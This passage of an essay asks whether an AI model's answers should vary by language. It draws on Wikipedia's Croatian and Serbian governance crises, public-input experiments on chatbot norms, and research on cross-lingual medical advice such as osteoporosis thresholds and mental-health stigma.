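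The text the group proposed in June 2026 does much less than that. In under 150 words, it says that articles should be "impartial and objective" and should summarize the range of information and views in reliable published sources. It calls this principle non-negotiable and says that neither agreement among editors nor any other policy can override it. All editions should follow it, and they are encouraged but not required to write it into a policy or their editing guidelines, or to refer to the common standard.

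Risker, a member of the working group, explains that the standard is mainly for small and young editions. Their leaders told the group that they lacked the time and experience to write their own core policies, and that a simple text would be more useful than a translation of a long one. English Wikipedia wouldn't have to change anything, because its policy already includes everything in the standard and much more.

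This short standard leaves out the parts of NPOV that cause the most trouble. It doesn't mention due weight, so an edition could comply by including every view, even if a fringe view took up half the article. It also doesn't explain how to recognize a reliable source. The imagined Amharic and Arabic articles about the dam would both meet the standard. The word "objective" may also mislead newcomers because, as Johnson and colleagues explain, NPOV relies on reliable sources, not on an unattainable ideal of objectivity.

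In a reply that The Signpost published under Risker's article, an editor who writes as ToBeFree thinks that there is no neutral point of view and that what Wikipedians call consensus is often a vote. Votes will have different results in different editions, and a global policy can't prevent this if people still have to apply it by consensus. ToBeFree therefore finds the standard's stated exemption from consensus ironic and expects it to be mostly symbolic.

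This seems right about disputes over particular articles. In practice, whichever editors turn up will decide what neutrality requires in an article about the dam. But the standard could still help in an edition with no written policy. A newcomer who objects to a one-sided article could point to a rule in her own language, and the people who wrote the article would have to explain how it complies.

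That would work only if there were enough editors to enforce the rule. *Wiki Hue* (2024), which compares how the Hindi and Urdu editions covered a controversial topic, warns that small editions may lack the resources to resist coordinated attempts to break the neutrality policy. Ten people who want to slant an article can outvote three who object, even if the three can cite the policy.

Discussion of the proposal opened on June 17, 2026, and was due to close on July 15. *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026), the Signpost's news column of August 2, doesn't include a result, and it remains unclear whether the proposal has been adopted.

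The column reports a dispute over Abstract Wikipedia, a more ambitious way to help small editions. Volunteers write an article once, in a form that software can turn into text in many languages. Editors were debating whether to pause the project's spread to more languages or close it, because some doubted that it was good enough for small editions to use. The Foundation replied that it was confident in its approach and that quality would improve over time. An edition that used these articles would adopt other people's decisions about which sources to use and how much space to give each view, as well as a shared principle of neutrality.

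## What happened when Wikipedia communities governed themselves

Wikipedia communities can write their own rules, but whether those rules deserve deference depends on who really made them. By about 2011, a small group of administrators had taken control of Croatian Wikipedia. They blocked people who disagreed with them and promoted a far-right version of history until 2020.

Croatian Wikipedia's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators, volunteers who can block other editors and delete pages, took over. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) uses interviews with editors to reconstruct what followed. For a time, the new leader was practically the only active bureaucrat, Wikipedia's word for someone who can appoint and remove administrators. Anyone who wanted authority had to get on with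 his circle. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's description of the group as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

Another leading member moved decisions into private chats on Discord and Telegram. He also installed two checkusers, who can see technical data that helps show whether one person is running several accounts. The group was using fake accounts to rig elections of administrators, and it now controlled the checkusers who should have caught this. One editor told the researchers, "We have admins who behave like medieval lords." One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Others repeatedly deleted additions on LGBT subjects over small points of language or style.

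The worst known example is the Croatian article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that the Ustaše, Croatia's fascist movement, ran while governing a Nazi puppet state. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that they murdered between 77,000 and 99,000 people there. Wikipedia's English, German, French and Spanish articles called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, described the whole Croatian edition as an incubator of right-wing radicalism.

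The Croatian article also gave known Holocaust deniers' much lower figures for the number of victims the same weight as historians' estimates. A reader could mistake this for neutrality, since the article reported two sides.

Several Croatian historians said they didn't consider Croatian Wikipedia reliable, and many Croatian editors left or had been blocked, so it would be wrong to call any of this a Croatian norm. An outsider who deferred to the edition in 2018 would have sided with a clique against other Croatians.

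Removing the group took more than a decade. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, dates editors' first complaints to about 2007. Volunteers finally banned the leader from all of the Foundation's projects in November 2020, in a public discussion open to every edition. Other administrators lost their powers around the same time.

In June 2021, the Foundation published an assessment by an anonymous outside expert who speaks the language. The assessment attributed the takeover partly to the 2003 decision to split the Serbo-Croatian edition. Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian understand each other, and that edition already served all of them. The split let editors sort themselves by political viewpoint, which left each new edition with fewer people likely to object. The assessment recommended that these communities choose administrators together and consider merging again. A Foundation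 official told Smallbones that the Foundation hadn't adequately understood the risks of dividing one language.

Local control recovered after the group was gone. New administrators began writing the missing rules. An editor who wrote about Croatia's minority languages told Kharazian and colleagues that the new administrators welcomed an article that would have been impossible before.

### Why Serbian Wikipedia did better

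Local control doesn't seem to lead to this every time. Kharazian and colleagues asked why the neighboring Serbian Wikipedia, which was the same age and faced similar nationalist pressure, seemed largely to avoid it.

| Edition | Started | Articles | Active editors per month | Devices reading it per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 2003 | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbian | 2003 | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
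| Bosnian | 2002 | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 2002 | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |

The monthly figures are averages since 2016. Serbian Wikipedia had far more editors than Croatian Wikipedia for an audience of about the same size. Serbian has more speakers, but the takeover may have caused part of the gap, because people stopped editing in a hostile environment.

Kharazian and colleagues conclude that three conditions together made the takeover possible. One is that the edition was worth capturing. The Croatian and Serbian editions both had large audiences and strong ties to a national identity. One editor called the Serbo-Croatian edition a place for outcasts. Few people look for an encyclopedia in "Serbo-Croatian", so nationalists had little to gain there.

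Another condition is that Croatian Wikipedia was closed to newcomers early on. By contrast, a founder of the Serbian edition made people administrators if they stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrats after two. This gave the edition many administrators who didn't owe their positions to one person and who disagreed with each other. Nationalists could also qualify, but one editor recalled an even split between liberals and right-wingers.

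The remaining condition is that authority on Croatian Wikipedia rested more on individuals than on written rules. As late as June 2021, its page about administrators described no way to remove one. Serbian Wikipedia had written rules on when administrators could block someone and how the community could remove an administrator. Only people with an account at least three months old and enough recent edits could vote, which made it harder to win votes with fake accounts. Serbia also had an active local Wikimedia organization, which didn't control the articles but whose public work made a quiet takeover more difficult.

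This comparison counts strongly against the claim that local control always fails. The two editions used the same software and wrote in nearly the same language, and the Foundation left both mostly alone. They differed in how people gained power and whether anyone could take it away. Someone deciding whether to defer to a local norm can ask the same two questions about the people who set it.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Kharazian and colleagues conducted 15 interviews in 2022, five with people from the Croatian edition and four with people from the Serbian one. None of the researchers spoke the local languages fluently, so they conducted the interviews in English and read the editors' discussions through Google Translate. Bri and Bayer (2024), in *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, add that the explanation is based on a single takeover. The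 interviewees also knew the outcome, which can make early choices look more decisive than they were.

Serbian Wikipedia's success now looks less certain too. On March 30, 2026, the Foundation banned at least six of the site's administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia projects, according to *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026). Two Serbian magazines had reported that the site contained nationalist accounts of the Yugoslav wars and pro-government wording about anti-corruption protests. But an experienced editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six didn't seem to be a coordinated group and included both supporters and opponents of the government.

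If these editors had captured the edition, the main example of successful local control would be a second failure. Nobody outside the Foundation can tell whether they had, because it gave no public reasons. Three other administrators gave up their powers soon afterward. A central authority may sometimes be the only way to rescue an edition, but if it doesn't explain its decisions, editors have no rule to follow or dispute.

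Kharazian and colleagues mention complaints of similar abuses in several other editions, including Azerbaijani Wikipedia, where editors linked them to false history about the Armenian genocide. Other cases are encouraging. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (Kurek, Budak and Gilbert, 2024) cites a study of how the Hindi, Urdu and English editions covered Kashmir, over which India and Pakistan have fought several wars. The articles differed in coverage and organization, but editors in all three languages tried to keep them neutral and free of political agendas.

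### Emphasis and denial at Srebrenica

Wikipedia editions can disagree even when no group has taken one over. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys after capturing the town of Srebrenica. Rogers and Sendijarevic (2012), in *Neutral or National Point of View?*, compared several editions' articles on these events, including their titles, sources, images and discussion pages. The articles had existed for at least five years, which gave editors time to reach agreement, but Rogers and Sendijarevic found that they still expressed national points of view. They attribute this to each edition's editors and the sources those editors used.

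Kharazian and colleagues summarize how Wikipedia's articles on Srebrenica differed by language. The Dutch article was about the "fall" of Srebrenica, and the English one was about the "massacre" that followed. The Bosnian and Croatian articles called the events genocide. An early version of the Serbian article played down the killings, and editors then fought over it.

Most of these accounts can be true together. Dutch readers may want to know how their own soldiers lost the town, and an article that begins with its fall can still describe the murders fully. But a version that plays down the killings is misleading if the other articles are right about how many people died. A developer can check a model's answers in two languages the same way, by asking whether both could be true. But this check wouldn't catch an article that gave the murders only one line.

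An edition can also be accurate about one crime but not another. Croatian Wikipedia called Srebrenica a genocide and later called Jasenovac a labor camp. Croatian nationalists presumably found it easy to admit what Serb forces did in 1995. So a community's sources can be excellent on its neighbors' history and poor on its own. A developer can judge how far to trust them by checking the subjects that embarrass that community.

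### When a local edition had the better norm

English Wikipedia isn't a safe standard for judging the other language editions. In 2019, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that English Wikipedia had for about 15 years presented as fact a false story that the Nazis gassed huge numbers of Poles at a camp in Warsaw.

The Bosnian edition used "genocide" in the title of its Srebrenica article, which is arguably a better word than the English edition's "massacre." The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia confirmed in 2004 that the killings were genocide, and the International Court of Justice agreed in 2007. "Massacre" is true but less exact. Rogers and Sendijarevic found that editors from the other editions also worked on the English article and kept contesting it, while Serbian editors often called it western, so it wasn't a neutral outside account. If a developer had made every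 language follow the English title, Bosnian readers would have lost the more precise term.

Chinese Wikipedia is a better example because it involves a rule, not just a word. Its editors decided early on to keep one edition for all Chinese speakers, with software that converts between traditional and simplified characters. Their rule against assuming that all readers live in one place also tells editors not to write from the point of view of China or its Han majority. English Wikipedia has no such policy, according to a 2009 paper that Bri and Bayer quote. A reader replied that English Wikipedia does encourage words that English speakers everywhere will understand, but that guidance is mostly about vocabulary. Bri and Bayer wonder whether a rule like the Chinese one, along with early conversion software, could have protected Croatian Wikipedia.

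A standard copied from English would have left this rule out, since English editors hadn't faced the problem it addresses. The best argument for letting communities write norms is probably that people who disagree but have to share an encyclopedia may work out a rule that no outsider would have thought of.

But good rules didn't protect the people who had to apply them. An editor whose name and address are known can be threatened, however well the edition's rules limit her power. In 2021, the Foundation banned seven users of Chinese Wikipedia and removed the powers of 12 more (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). It said that some people had sought the community's trust to advance an agenda, and that others were vulnerable to pressure from outside groups because they were already trusted.

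### Do a model's speakers govern it?

Croatian speakers who use an AI model are in a weaker position than Croatian Wikipedia's editors were, even during the takeover. The editors could see the bad articles, find out which account had written each sentence, and complain in public until other volunteers acted. A person who gets a bad answer about Jasenovac from a chatbot can't see where it came from or whether others got the same one. She also can't propose a rule or vote to repeal one. The developer either wrote the norm behind the answer or let the model pick it up from the training text.

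Speakers of a language can influence a model by writing the text it learns from, rating its answers and switching to a competitor, but this doesn't give them authority over it. Most people who posted in Croatian in 2010 didn't know they were helping to train a chatbot, and a government can add far more text than they can. Paid raters follow the developer's instructions. The company may not be able to tell a user who left because an answer was insulting from one who found a cheaper product.

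A more serious objection is that Wikipedia's editors don't represent speakers either. Serbian Wikipedia had about one active editor for every 23,000 native speakers. The editors were never elected, and most readers probably don't know that the editors have rules. But the editors have authority only over an encyclopedia they write themselves, nearly anyone can join them, and they can change a rule through public argument. The speakers of a language don't build the AI model they use, and they can't join the people who do or change its rules through public argument.

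Judging by the three conditions from the Croatian case, a popular chatbot also seems rather exposed to capture. It has an enormous audience, so it is valuable to control. Its users can't join the group that governs it. Some developers publish formal rules, a stronger constraint than Croatian Wikipedia's administrators faced, but they can rewrite those rules whenever they like. In May 2025, a single unauthorized change to Grok's hidden instructions made it insert claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers.

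### Asking the public

Developers have tried a few times to get norms from the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants cast about 38,000 votes on short statements and added more than 1,100 statements of their own. Software grouped people who voted alike, and the organizers kept statements that had support across the groups. They rewrote these as principles, trained a model on them, and compared it with one trained on principles that Anthropic had written.

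The two sets of principles shared about half of their ideas. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The model trained on it was as good at language and math as the other model and showed less social bias on a standard test. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. Public input can change how a model behaves without making it less capable.

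The method drops statements that one group supports and another opposes, so it finds a shared minimum but doesn't settle the norms that divide communities. All the participants were also American. When Anthropic released Claude 3 the next year, it said it had taken one principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights. Anthropic, not the participants, decided which principle to use, though it may have chosen well.

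In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers on sensitive subjects and compared their judgments with its *Model Spec*. It adopted some of the changes these judgments suggested and declined others. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University had about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discuss chatbots, but the participants could only advise. Neither project let speakers of a language set or repeal the norms for answers in that language.

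An elected panel could have that power. Suppose a developer let Swahili speakers elect 20 people to write norms for Swahili answers. The developer would have to decide whether Kenyans and Tanzanians vote together, and whether someone in London who speaks Swahili only with her parents may vote. The Croatian case suggests that the panel would also need public debates, fixed terms, a way to remove members, and a check against fake accounts in its elections. Even then, an election in a small language might attract so few voters that 50 organized people could win it.

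Choosing members by lot would make this kind of capture harder, because a clique can't arrange for its members to be drawn. It wouldn't protect members from threats, though. A panel on Chinese-language answers would need people from mainland China, and they could go to prison for a vote about Tiananmen. Secret ballots and anonymous members would help, but they would also hide who was responsible for a rule.

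National regulators already have the authority that such panels lack, at least within their borders, but Russia shows what can go wrong. Fortune (2023) reported that a Moscow court had fined Wikipedia for refusing to remove a Russian-language article about the invasion of Ukraine. In November 2026, prosecutors warned the Wikimedia Foundation that they could declare it an "undesirable organisation" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’*, 2026). This would block its sites in Russia and put Russians who volunteer for it at risk, even abroad. Russian speakers in Riga or Almaty had no vote on these decisions, and voters in Russia have no fair way to replace the officials responsible.

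A regulator in a democracy has a much better claim, but Germany's parliament can't decide for Austrians, who would get the same German-language answers.

The powers of such a body should depend on the kind of norm, whoever its members are. Swahili speakers are the right people to judge which forms of address are rude or which word for a disability is insulting, and a developer could reasonably accept their vote even if it found the result odd. They could also recommend sources the developer doesn't know. But a vote can't settle historical facts, such as what happened at the Jasenovac camp. Croatian Wikipedia's article on the camp would have been just as false if its administrators had won every election honestly.

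## Which answers should stay the same: the case of medicine

How a drug works is a matter of fact too, but the right medical advice can depend on where a patient lives. Medicine is also the field where researchers have argued most directly about whether a model's answers should change with the language.

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) reviews this research and identifies two camps. One treats a different answer in another language as an error. Researchers in this camp usually build tests by translating medical questions and keeping the original answer key. For example, two groups translated questions from a Spanish medical licensing exam and kept the Spanish doctors' answers without consulting doctors from other countries. Another group measured answers in several languages against English ones and concluded that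 it is "better to ask in English".

The other camp thinks the correct answer may depend on where people speak the language. Its best evidence concerns official guidelines. Countries differ on when and how to screen for bowel cancer, and one study in the review found that ChatGPT couldn't reliably give the advice for the right country. Some in this camp want models to know more about traditional Chinese medicine, or about the herbal remedies that many Africans rely on.

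Each camp is right about some questions. Alendronate, a common osteoporosis drug, slows the cells that break down bone. It works the same way in every country, so a model that describes a different mechanism in German is wrong. Whether a particular patient should take alendronate can depend on the country, because countries set different thresholds for treatment. Bui and colleagues found no test for models that separates these two kinds of question.

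### One disease, three guidelines

Osteoporosis makes bones weak enough to break easily. According to *Similarities and differences between European guidelines for the management of postmenopausal osteoporosis*, national guidelines define the disease the same way but differ considerably on how doctors should estimate a patient's fracture risk.

Bui and colleagues contrast the United States with the German-speaking countries. American doctors use FRAX, a calculator with about ten variables, while the German-language tool has around 50 more. But the German-speaking countries also differ from each other. Austria uses FRAX, while *Recommendations for the optimal use of bone forming agents in osteoporosis* notes that Germany doesn't. The rules for starting treatment appear in *Updates on the Role of DXA* for the United States, in Pfeil and Lange's *Update DVO-Leitlinie 2023* (2024) for Germany,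 and in *Osteoporose* (Dimai, Muschitz and colleagues, 2024) for Austria.

| | United States | Germany | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the risk estimate | 10 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Fractures that count | Hip, spine, forearm or upper arm, with a separate figure for the hip | Hip or spine | Same as the United States |
| Risk at which treatment starts | 20% for any of these, or 3% for the hip, if bone density is moderately low | 3% | Depends on age: 12.5% for any, or 2.7% for the hip, at 60; 21.3% or 7.1% from 70 |

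Take a woman of 72 with moderately low bone density who has never broken a bone. Suppose her ten-year risk is 18% for any of these fractures and 5% for a broken hip. She qualifies for treatment under the American rule because her hip risk is above 3%, but she falls short of both Austrian thresholds. For a woman of 60 with risks of 15% and 2%, it's the other way round. (In practice, the two countries' versions of FRAX would also give the same woman different risks, because each version uses national data.)

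The American and Austrian thresholds differ because people responsible for different health systems decided when treatment is worthwhile, not because either country is mistaken about bones. The American thresholds come from population studies and a cost-benefit analysis. Up to age 70, the Austrian thresholds match the fracture risk of a woman of the same age who has already had a fracture.

Some of the disagreement is scientific, though. Germany switched from a ten-year estimate to a three-year one in 2023, while Dimai and colleagues write that periods shorter than ten years don't help to classify a patient's risk. A model would mislead users if it described this as a cultural difference between Germany and Austria. A model that chose its guideline by language would give German-speaking patients in Munich and Vienna the same one, which would be wrong for one of them.

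### A survey with two answers

Bui and colleagues also surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States, including 170 people in medicine, 121 in natural language processing (the field that builds and studies language software) and 57 anthropologists. They had to choose between two positions. The first was that the language of a question should not influence the answer, which should depend only on current scientific knowledge. The second was that language belongs to a cultural identity with its own concepts of illness and healing, so the answer should refer to medical practices in that culture.

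At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. The other professions were divided. Among medical respondents, 65% in Germany chose consistency, while 57% in the United States and 47% in Spain chose adaptation. The difference between Germany and the United States was statistically significant. But of the six groups in medicine and language software, only the German medical respondents differed significantly from an even split.

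Bui and colleagues suggest that American doctors may be more aware of cultural differences in medicine. As evidence, they show that the share of medical papers on cultural topics is highest in the United States, followed by Spain and then Germany, which is the same order as support for adaptation. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of three countries would match one time in six.

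The forced choice between two positions is a bigger problem. A doctor in Munich might want every patient there to hear about the German guideline, including those who ask in Turkish. The first position doesn't mention guidelines, and under the second, the Turkish speaker would get an answer based on medical practice in Turkey. Respondents could write in their own answers, but the researchers assigned these to one of the two positions where they could and dropped the rest.

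The survey also didn't separate what a model says from how it says it. People left 44 relevant comments at the end, and the most common main point, made in 13 of them, was that the medical content should stay the same and the communication should adapt. The main point of eight others was that a language isn't a culture. So some people who chose opposite answers may have agreed about what a chatbot should do.

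The survey also included only 17 to 20 anthropologists from each country. Some medical respondents gave graduation years as late as 2030, so some of them seem to have been students. All three countries are rich and Western, and the survey did not include patients. It is good evidence that experts disagree when they face this choice, but weak evidence about which policy a developer should adopt.

Bui and colleagues then tested whether models could stand in for the experts. They told 11 open models to answer as a medical professional, a language-software researcher or an anthropologist from one of the three countries. As anthropologists, the models chose consistency 16% of the time, close to the 19% for real anthropologists. But they chose it 84% of the time as medical professionals and 80% as software researchers, compared with 54% and 61% for the real experts. The models also failed to reproduce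 the difference between German and American doctors.

When asked whether language should affect an answer, the models responded differently in different languages. In the medical role, they chose consistency 84% of the time in English and 69% in German. Without any role, the model Aya Expanse chose adaptation in all 20 attempts in English and all 20 in German, but consistency in all 20 in Spanish. Because the models' responses vary with language, a developer who wants to know what doctors think will have to ask doctors.

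### What happened when researchers compared the answers

Research on mental health provides some of the more worrying examples in support of keeping answers consistent across languages. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 standard questionnaires about the stigma of mental illness in English and Chinese. On a questionnaire about the shame of seeking therapy, where higher scores mean more stigma, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 out of 5 in Chinese and 2.33 in English. Most of the other scales also showed more stigma in Chinese, though some differences were tiny and Qwen3 showed none on one scale.

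The models also rated the severity of depression in social media posts, which may affect people even if a chatbot's answers to a questionnaire don't. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts in Chinese but not in English, and of 11 in English but not in Chinese. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17. Neither model was good at the task in either language, with accuracy between 42% and 45%. Both tended to exaggerate the mildest cases in both languages, though their ratings of these were a little better in Chinese.

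Xu and Hu allow that differences like these could reflect harmful unreliability, meaningful cultural variation or both. For the severity ratings, unreliability seems much more likely. The researchers had translated the posts from English, so both versions described the same people with the same degree of depression.

In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) varied language and country separately. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to respond as a person from China or the United States whose friend complains of having no energy and trouble concentrating. The models rated how likely they were to recommend a therapist, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o averaged 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and the country made no significant difference. DeepSeek averaged 70 in English and 46 in Chinese, and its ratings were also lower when it responded as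 a person from China than as one from the United States.

The models may be imitating people here, as instructed. Jia and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chinese-English bilinguals had more positive attitudes about mental health issues when they read about them in English. But even if a model has learned a real attitude from Chinese speakers, a developer has little reason to preserve it in medical advice, because stigma discourages people from getting treatment. A model can adjust its tone to spare a patient embarrassment and still suggest seeing a doctor.

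These experiments used fairly old models, and newer ones may do better on plainly clinical questions. Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, put 36 questions about a hip disease to six leading models from mid-2026, including Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Clinical accuracy was much the same in English and Chinese, and no answer in either language was seriously unsafe. But a test of accuracy alone would not have shown that ChatGPT's Chinese answers gave patients less they could act on than its English answers did, and more often left out minor safety advice.

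### Good advice that failed an American test

The adaptation camp's clearest example comes from Mumbai. Myna Bolo is a WhatsApp chatbot that an Indian charity built to answer women's questions about sexual and reproductive health. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, Manvi S et al., 2025) graded 244 of its answers with HealthBench, OpenAI's test for medical chatbots. The scores were consistently low, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly.

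One question was whether a woman can breastfeed in public and what the laws are. Myna Bolo replied that India has no specific laws against it and suggested a shawl for privacy, while HealthBench's criteria called for mentioning American legal protections. On the cost of a contraceptive coil, Myna Bolo explained that Indian government hospitals fit one for free, but the criteria called for American insurance rules and prices in dollars.

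Bui and colleagues describe these as answers in local languages, but Dey and colleagues tested the chatbot in English. This makes the example more useful because it shows that a question in English can require an answer specific to India. The fault lies partly in a mismatch between the test and the chatbot, since the breastfeeding question doesn't specify where the woman lives. Mentioning that laws differ would be helpful in a general chatbot but is unnecessary in one for women in Mumbai.

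Some of the chatbot's other answers are harder to defend. Asked which fish are safe during pregnancy, it recommended local species such as rohu and katla but didn't list the high-mercury fish to avoid, as HealthBench required. Dey and colleagues object that the required list reflects the American market. But the list includes shark and king mackerel, and people in Mumbai eat shark and surmai, a close relative of king mackerel, so a warning about large predatory fish would probably have been useful there too. Another woman wrote that she had given birth two weeks earlier, cried every day and didn't know how to find therapy. The chatbot told her this was normal, suggested turmeric milk and meditation, and advised seeing a doctor if the feelings didn't go away. HealthBench required the names of antidepressants, which may be wrong for a chatbot to offer, but a woman in that state should be told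 to see a doctor soon, wherever she lives.

The charity that runs Myna Bolo helped write the paper, and two of the authors did the main review of Myna Bolo's answers, so the judgment that many low-scoring answers were sound needs an independent check.

Nobody in either camp seems to have tested which policy is better for patients. Bui and colleagues found no study that did, and the other recent research doesn't test this either. Cao and colleagues graded answers without involving patients. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026) calls cultural adaptation "a prerequisite for effectiveness", but its examples, such as a Thai chatbot for older people that drew on Buddhist principles, mostly concern trust and use, and people can trust bad advice. A proper test would randomly assign patients to a consistent or an adapted chatbot and check whether they got the right treatment.

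### Answers that state their scope

The two camps are easier to reconcile when an answer includes the country it applies to. Suppose someone asks, "My mother is 72 and has low bone density. Does she need medication?" A model might reply that she does if her ten-year risk of a major fracture is at least 20%. That answer is incomplete even as American advice, and it is wrong for Germany.

A better answer would begin, "In Germany, the 2023 guideline recommends medication if her risk of breaking a hip or a vertebra in the next three years is at least 3%." That sentence is true in German, Turkish and English because it names the country whose practice it describes, without implying that other countries follow the same rule. The date matters too, because the 2017 guideline used a ten-year risk.

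Under this approach, the content of the answer depends on the question and the place of treatment, and the language affects only the wording. Turkish and German speakers in Berlin get the same advice, while a German speaker in Vienna gets advice based on Austrian rules. This satisfies the consistency camp, because the same patient gets the same answer in every language, and it should satisfy most of the adaptation camp, because answers can still vary by country.

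Language is a weak sign of where someone lives, so the model often has to ask where the mother will be treated. If it can't find out, it can explain the factors doctors everywhere consider, such as her age and any earlier fractures, and add that countries set different thresholds. It shouldn't list every guideline. Dey and colleagues report that the women they work with, many of whom have limited literacy, prefer brief answers with clear next steps.

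The model also needs accurate information about the guideline it names. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) checked whether the guideline titles that models gave were real. No model reliably gave real titles for any country or international body, and the share that were real never exceeded 60%. An invented German guideline is worse than a vague answer because it sounds as if someone has checked it. Letting the model look up the current document would help.

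Medical advice sometimes depends on a patient's plans rather than their country. For example, many Muslims with diabetes fast during Ramadan, although the religion exempts people whose illness makes it dangerous. Advice on adjusting their medicines needs only the condition "if you plan to fast", in English or Arabic. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for this advice in both languages and judged the answers by the same international guideline. About 77% of the answers in each language followed it fully. Harmful or contradictory advice was more common in Arabic (14% compared with 8%), but the researchers found no statistically significant effect of language.

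Models are not yet good at adapting advice to values they infer from a patient's earlier conversations, though some would prefer this approach. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola et al., 2026) tested it with 60 invented patients from six cultures, some of whom followed a given custom and some of whom didn't. When the conversation showed that a patient followed a custom, GPT-5.2 adapted its advice only 6.5% of the time. It scored 52% with patients who avoided the custom, but it scored 47% with the same patients when it couldn't see the conversation, so it was probably leaving the customs out. Until models improve at this, a patient is better off with an answer that includes "if you plan to fast" than with one based on a guess about her religion.

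A model can also avoid a question by stating the scope of a claim. "Practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine often use this herb" may be true in every language, but a patient usually wants to know whether the herb works, and that doesn't depend on where she lives. Other questions are about what someone should do. In some countries, families expect a doctor to tell them about a cancer before telling the patient. A model can explain to a patient's daughter the custom and the law where he is being treated, but she may still ask whether she should tell him, and she can't get that answer from a guideline.

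### Borders, slurs and taboos

The same method suits most questions about disputed territory, since a model can say who governs Ceuta and who claims it. But some tasks need a single answer. An address form has room for one country, and a parcel for Ceuta needs "Spain" on the label whatever the sender thinks of Morocco's claim. The model can fill in "Spain" so that the parcel arrives, without taking a position on who owns Ceuta.

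Stating the scope of a claim helps only when the truth varies with that scope, as it does for laws and medical guidelines, which differ between countries. Past events are the same in every country, so adding "in Croatia" to the false claim that Jasenovac was a labor camp does not make it true.

The method works for explaining slurs. In Britain, "spaz" is a serious insult to disabled people, while many Americans have used it to mean clumsy or out of control. A model can explain both uses to everyone, in any language. But if someone asks for song lyrics, the model can't fit a note about British usage into them. In 2022, Lizzo and Beyoncé each removed the word from a song after disabled people complained. They had listeners in many countries, so no single country's norm applied, and they lost very little by replacing the word. A model writing for an unknown audience can usually replace such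 a word too.

Sometimes a taboo affects only how an answer should be worded. When a woman asked the chatbot Myna Bolo about a late period, it suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance" instead of asking whether she was sexually active. Dey and colleagues defend this because premarital sex is taboo in India, and most women would understand the phrase. But a teenager who has never had sex education may not know whether there is a chance she is pregnant. If the tactful wording leaves her without that information, the substance of the answer has changed, and the model should add a plain explanation.

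The method fails when fulfilling the request would break the taboo. A model can explain in every language that many Muslims consider pictures of Muhammad forbidden, and that some Muslim artists in Persia and the Ottoman Empire painted him anyway. But if someone asks for such a picture, the model has to either draw it or decline.
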